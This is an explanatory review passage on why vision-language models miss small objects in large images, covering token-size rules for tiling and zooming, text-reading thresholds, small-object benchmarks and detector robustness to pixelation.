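*Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) uses a task closer to object detection. The model receives an image and an example of the target, such as a symbol in an architectural drawing, and must return the centre of every matching object. A point is correct if it lies within half the target's size of the true centre. Shi, Gan and Jiang sent about 187,000 requests to 12 models.

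They identify two reasons for misses. The target may span too few tokens, or one request may require the model to search and report too much. The number of tokens a target spans on each side is

*S* = *ms*/*t*,

where *m* is the target's size in the original image, *s* is the factor by which the image is resized, and *t* is the width of a token in pixels. In one drawing of 11,236 × 7,698 pixels, the symbols are 74 pixels wide. If the drawing has to fit into 2,500 tokens of 32 × 32 pixels, each symbol shrinks to 13 pixels and *S* is 0.40.

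Users of Gemini 3.8 can change the number of tokens without changing the image. The model found 44 per cent of symbols 8 pixels wide with about 257 tokens, 54 per cent with about 1,090 and 71 per cent with about 2,210. The images contained the same detail each time, so some of the misses at the lower settings must have come from how the model encoded that detail.

Models also differ in how large a target must be, measured in tokens, before they find it. Gemini 2.5 found half of the targets when they were 1.28 tokens wide, while several newer models needed less than 0.3. Shi and colleagues also measured the smallest size at which recall and precision both reached 90 per cent. It was 0.63 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.57 for GPT-6.1, 0.76 for Gemini 3.8 and 0.29 for Gemini 4. Gemini 4 receives as many tokens per image as Gemini 3.8, so a better network can evidently extract more from the same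 number of tokens.

One test measured the effect of having more to report by adding symbols to an image without changing their size. Qwen3-VL found every symbol when there were two but only 22 per cent when there were 96, although no length limit cut off its answers. Another test packed eight pieces of a drawing into one image without shrinking them, and GPT-5.6's recall fell from 77 to 47 per cent. Half of the packed images contained no more than four targets, so the amount of material to search must matter as well as the number of objects to list. GPT-6.1 showed no decline on simple images, even with 324 targets.

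Shi and colleagues also compared the effects of cropping and enlarging on 14 large drawings, using models that could choose regions to examine closely. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. For GPT-5.6, returning each region without enlarging it produced no clear gain. Enlarging the same pixels raised F1 by 0.11, and using the original pixels added only another 0.01. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the original pixels produced a clear gain (0.09). Removing the background was therefore not the main benefit of zooming for either model, at least on line drawings.

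### When splitting an image is safe

Users can split a large image into overlapping pieces, as engineers do for detectors, and send each piece in a separate request. Shi and colleagues prove that splitting cannot lower expected recall if every piece shows the targets with at least as many tokens as the whole image did and neighbouring pieces overlap by at least the size of one target. Without overlap, dividing their images into quarters would have cut through 9 to 19 per cent of the targets.

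The first condition is easy to break by accident. One procedure resized every drawing so that its symbols were 44 pixels wide, then cut it into tiles. This enlarged the symbols in big drawings but shrank those in a small one from 2.86 to 1.40 tokens wide, and GPT-5.4's recall on that drawing fell from 100 to 75 per cent. Across all the data, splits that shrank targets lowered recall by an average of 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the size and number of targets. Splits that never shrank targets raised recall by 10 to 46 points where the targets were under 1.5 tokens wide before the split.

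Their rule is to show every target at least 1.5 tokens wide, and never narrower than it appears in the whole image. The table gives recall before and after applying the rule to 34 architectural drawings and 60 large floor plans.

| Model | Drawings | Floor plans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97% → 100% | 63% → 61% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83% → 92% | 51% → 56% |
| Gemini 4 | 85% → 98% | 50% → 57% |
| Gemini 3.8 | 62% → 90% | 25% → 43% |
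| Qwen3-VL | 37% → 56% | 5% → 12% |

The gains are statistically significant for Gemini 3.8 and Qwen3-VL on both sets, and for Gemini 4 on the drawings. The requests used 3.1 to 8.6 times as many tokens as before. Token use rises quickly with the level of detail because doubling a target's width in tokens requires about four times as many tokens for the whole image.

The proof also assumes that more tokens and less surrounding content never make a model worse on average. The assumption about tokens failed for some very large inputs to OpenAI's models. In GPT-5.6's high-resolution mode, F1 on the large drawings fell from 0.89 to 0.33, even though each symbol received more tokens.

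The second assumption is reasonable for a printed symbol, which looks the same wherever it appears. It may fail for an object that is recognizable only from its surroundings, such as the blurred keyboard on a desk in the example from Jamali and colleagues. Splitting also helped on 150 photographs of natural scenes, raising F1 for small objects by 0.14 for GPT-5.6 and 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But the models had an example of the target and the photographs contained many similar objects, so the surroundings probably mattered less than in an ordinary scene.

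### How small is too small

Vohra and Xu measured the smallest text that each of seven models could read. They printed random five-character codes on plain grey backgrounds of four sizes and marked each code with a red ring to make it easy to find. The table gives the height of a capital letter, in pixels of the original image, at which each model read half of the codes correctly.

| Model and limit | 1,024 pixels wide | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,000 |
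|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, newer limit | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, earlier limit | 4.3 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 21.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, newer limit | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, earlier limit | 4.4 | 6.8 | 12.5 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |

Under Claude's newer limit, the two largest backgrounds keep 1.74 times as many pixels in each direction as under the earlier one. If shrinking alone made the text unreadable, letters should need to be 1.74 times as tall under the earlier limit. On the largest background, the measured ratios were 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. On the next largest, both were about 1.55, so shrinking may not explain everything there.

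These sizes are not safe thresholds for objects in photographs. On the largest background, Sonnet could read letters only about an eighth of a token high after shrinking, far below the 1.5 tokens in Shi and colleagues' rule, but the letters had high contrast and the ring showed the model where to look. Tokens are also an inconsistent measure of detail. Gemini 3.8 Flash read letters 0.15 tokens high on the smallest background and 0.06 tokens high on the largest, apparently because each of its tokens covers more pixels in a large image.

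Vohra and Xu then asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs. The model received each photograph whole, as an overview with four or nine overlapping tiles, or as an overview with a close-up of a region it had first chosen. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Whole photograph | Up to nine tiles | Chosen close-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
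| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.7 | 82.2 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's low first score is misleading because OpenAI's service rejected 215 of the photographs as too large. The model scored 79.0 per cent on the rest.

Shrinking explains only part of the gain from tiles. Claude received 304 of the photographs at full size, and tiles still raised accuracy on them by 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. On the photographs that the service had shrunk, the gains were 16.8 and 17.2 points. Tiles also changed correct answers to wrong ones on 8 to 37 questions per model, although some of these changes may be due to chance.

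The researchers tried to use the text test to predict which photographs needed tiles. They sent a photograph whole if a detail 16 pixels high would remain readable. For Claude and Gemini, almost every photograph passed this check, and accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower than with tiles for every photograph. The target objects in V\*Bench have a median shorter side of 36 pixels, well above the limit of 16, yet tiles improved accuracy there by 8 to 18 points.

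A model's answer can reveal that a detail was lost, but more reliably for some models than for others. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model got right only with tiles. Given the whole photograph, Claude and Gemini answered that they could not tell in about half of these cases. Gemini gave a confident wrong answer in 43 to 48 per cent of them, compared with 5 to 9 per cent for Claude.

### Scores on small-object benchmarks

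Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?*, tested 15 models on 18,204 multiple-choice questions about objects of at most 1,024 square pixels, COCO's limit for small objects. The pictures are of street, aerial and underwater scenes. The best model, GPT-5.2, answered 58.97 per cent of the questions correctly, and InternVL3.5-14B, an open model, answered 58.65 per cent correctly. People scored 82.50 per cent, and guessing would score 25 per cent.

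How models compare with people depends strongly on the task. In street scenes, GPT-5.2 scored 46 per cent at choosing the correct box for an object, while people scored 100 per cent. At counting objects of a named class, it scored 87 per cent and people scored 81 per cent. The human scores for street scenes are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests that people answered only about 21 questions of each kind, so a small difference in scores could be due to chance.

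Training a small Qwen model on 11,226 questions similar to those in the benchmark raised its accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.7 points. This is weak evidence that the model's main problem was not a lack of training examples with small objects, because the extra training was brief and adjusted only a small part of the network. The benchmark has no matching questions about larger objects, so it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from size.

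Some later models still missed most very small targets in crowded scenes. *Four Tokens to Find Waldo* (2026) tests models on WaldoBench, where the target usually fills at most 0.1 per cent of the image and an answer counts as correct if it falls within 5 per cent of the true position. With automatic zooming, Claude Opus 4.8 found 37.7 per cent of the targets, GPT-5.5 found 35.8 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 26.4 per cent. Two open models that processed the image without zooming found none. The three commercial models often stopped at look-alikes, so resolution was not the only difficulty.

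### Open-vocabulary detectors and image noise

Open-vocabulary detectors, such as YOLO-World, also combine images with text. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested six of these detectors on images degraded by pixelation, motion blur or distortion from turbulent air. They pixelated images by shrinking them and enlarging them again, which removes detail but keeps every object the same size in pixels.

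Pathak and colleagues measured robustness as the share of a detector's accuracy that remains after images are degraded. GLIP-T, for example, scored 46.6 AP on clean COCO images and 26.2 on pixelated ones, so its robustness was 0.56. Detectors were more robust on large objects than on small ones. When they compared classes under pixelation, robustness correlated with the average size of a class's objects (0.52 on COCO and 0.45 on ODinW-13, a group of 13 smaller datasets), but barely with how often the class appeared (about 0.02).

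The lost-detail explanation predicts this pattern. If pixelation cuts resolution eightfold, an object 32 pixels wide keeps only as much detail as one 4 pixels wide, and a 160-pixel object keeps as much as a 20-pixel one. The near-zero correlation with class frequency does not rule out an effect of object sizes in the training data, because a common class may still appear at only a few sizes.

The correlations are also weak evidence about cause. A correlation of 0.52 means average size accounts for about 27 per cent of the variation between COCO's classes. Classes differ in shape and surroundings as well as size, and the most robust ones include stop signs and parking meters, which look distinctive and often appear alone. Detectors were very robust in images with fewer than three objects and became less robust as the number rose to about ten. About half of the images in ODinW-13 contain a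 single object, compared with 12 per cent in COCO, and its objects are larger. Either difference could explain why detectors were more robust on ODinW-13. To isolate size, an experimenter could photograph the same objects from several distances, keep the number of objects constant and apply the same pixelation to every image.
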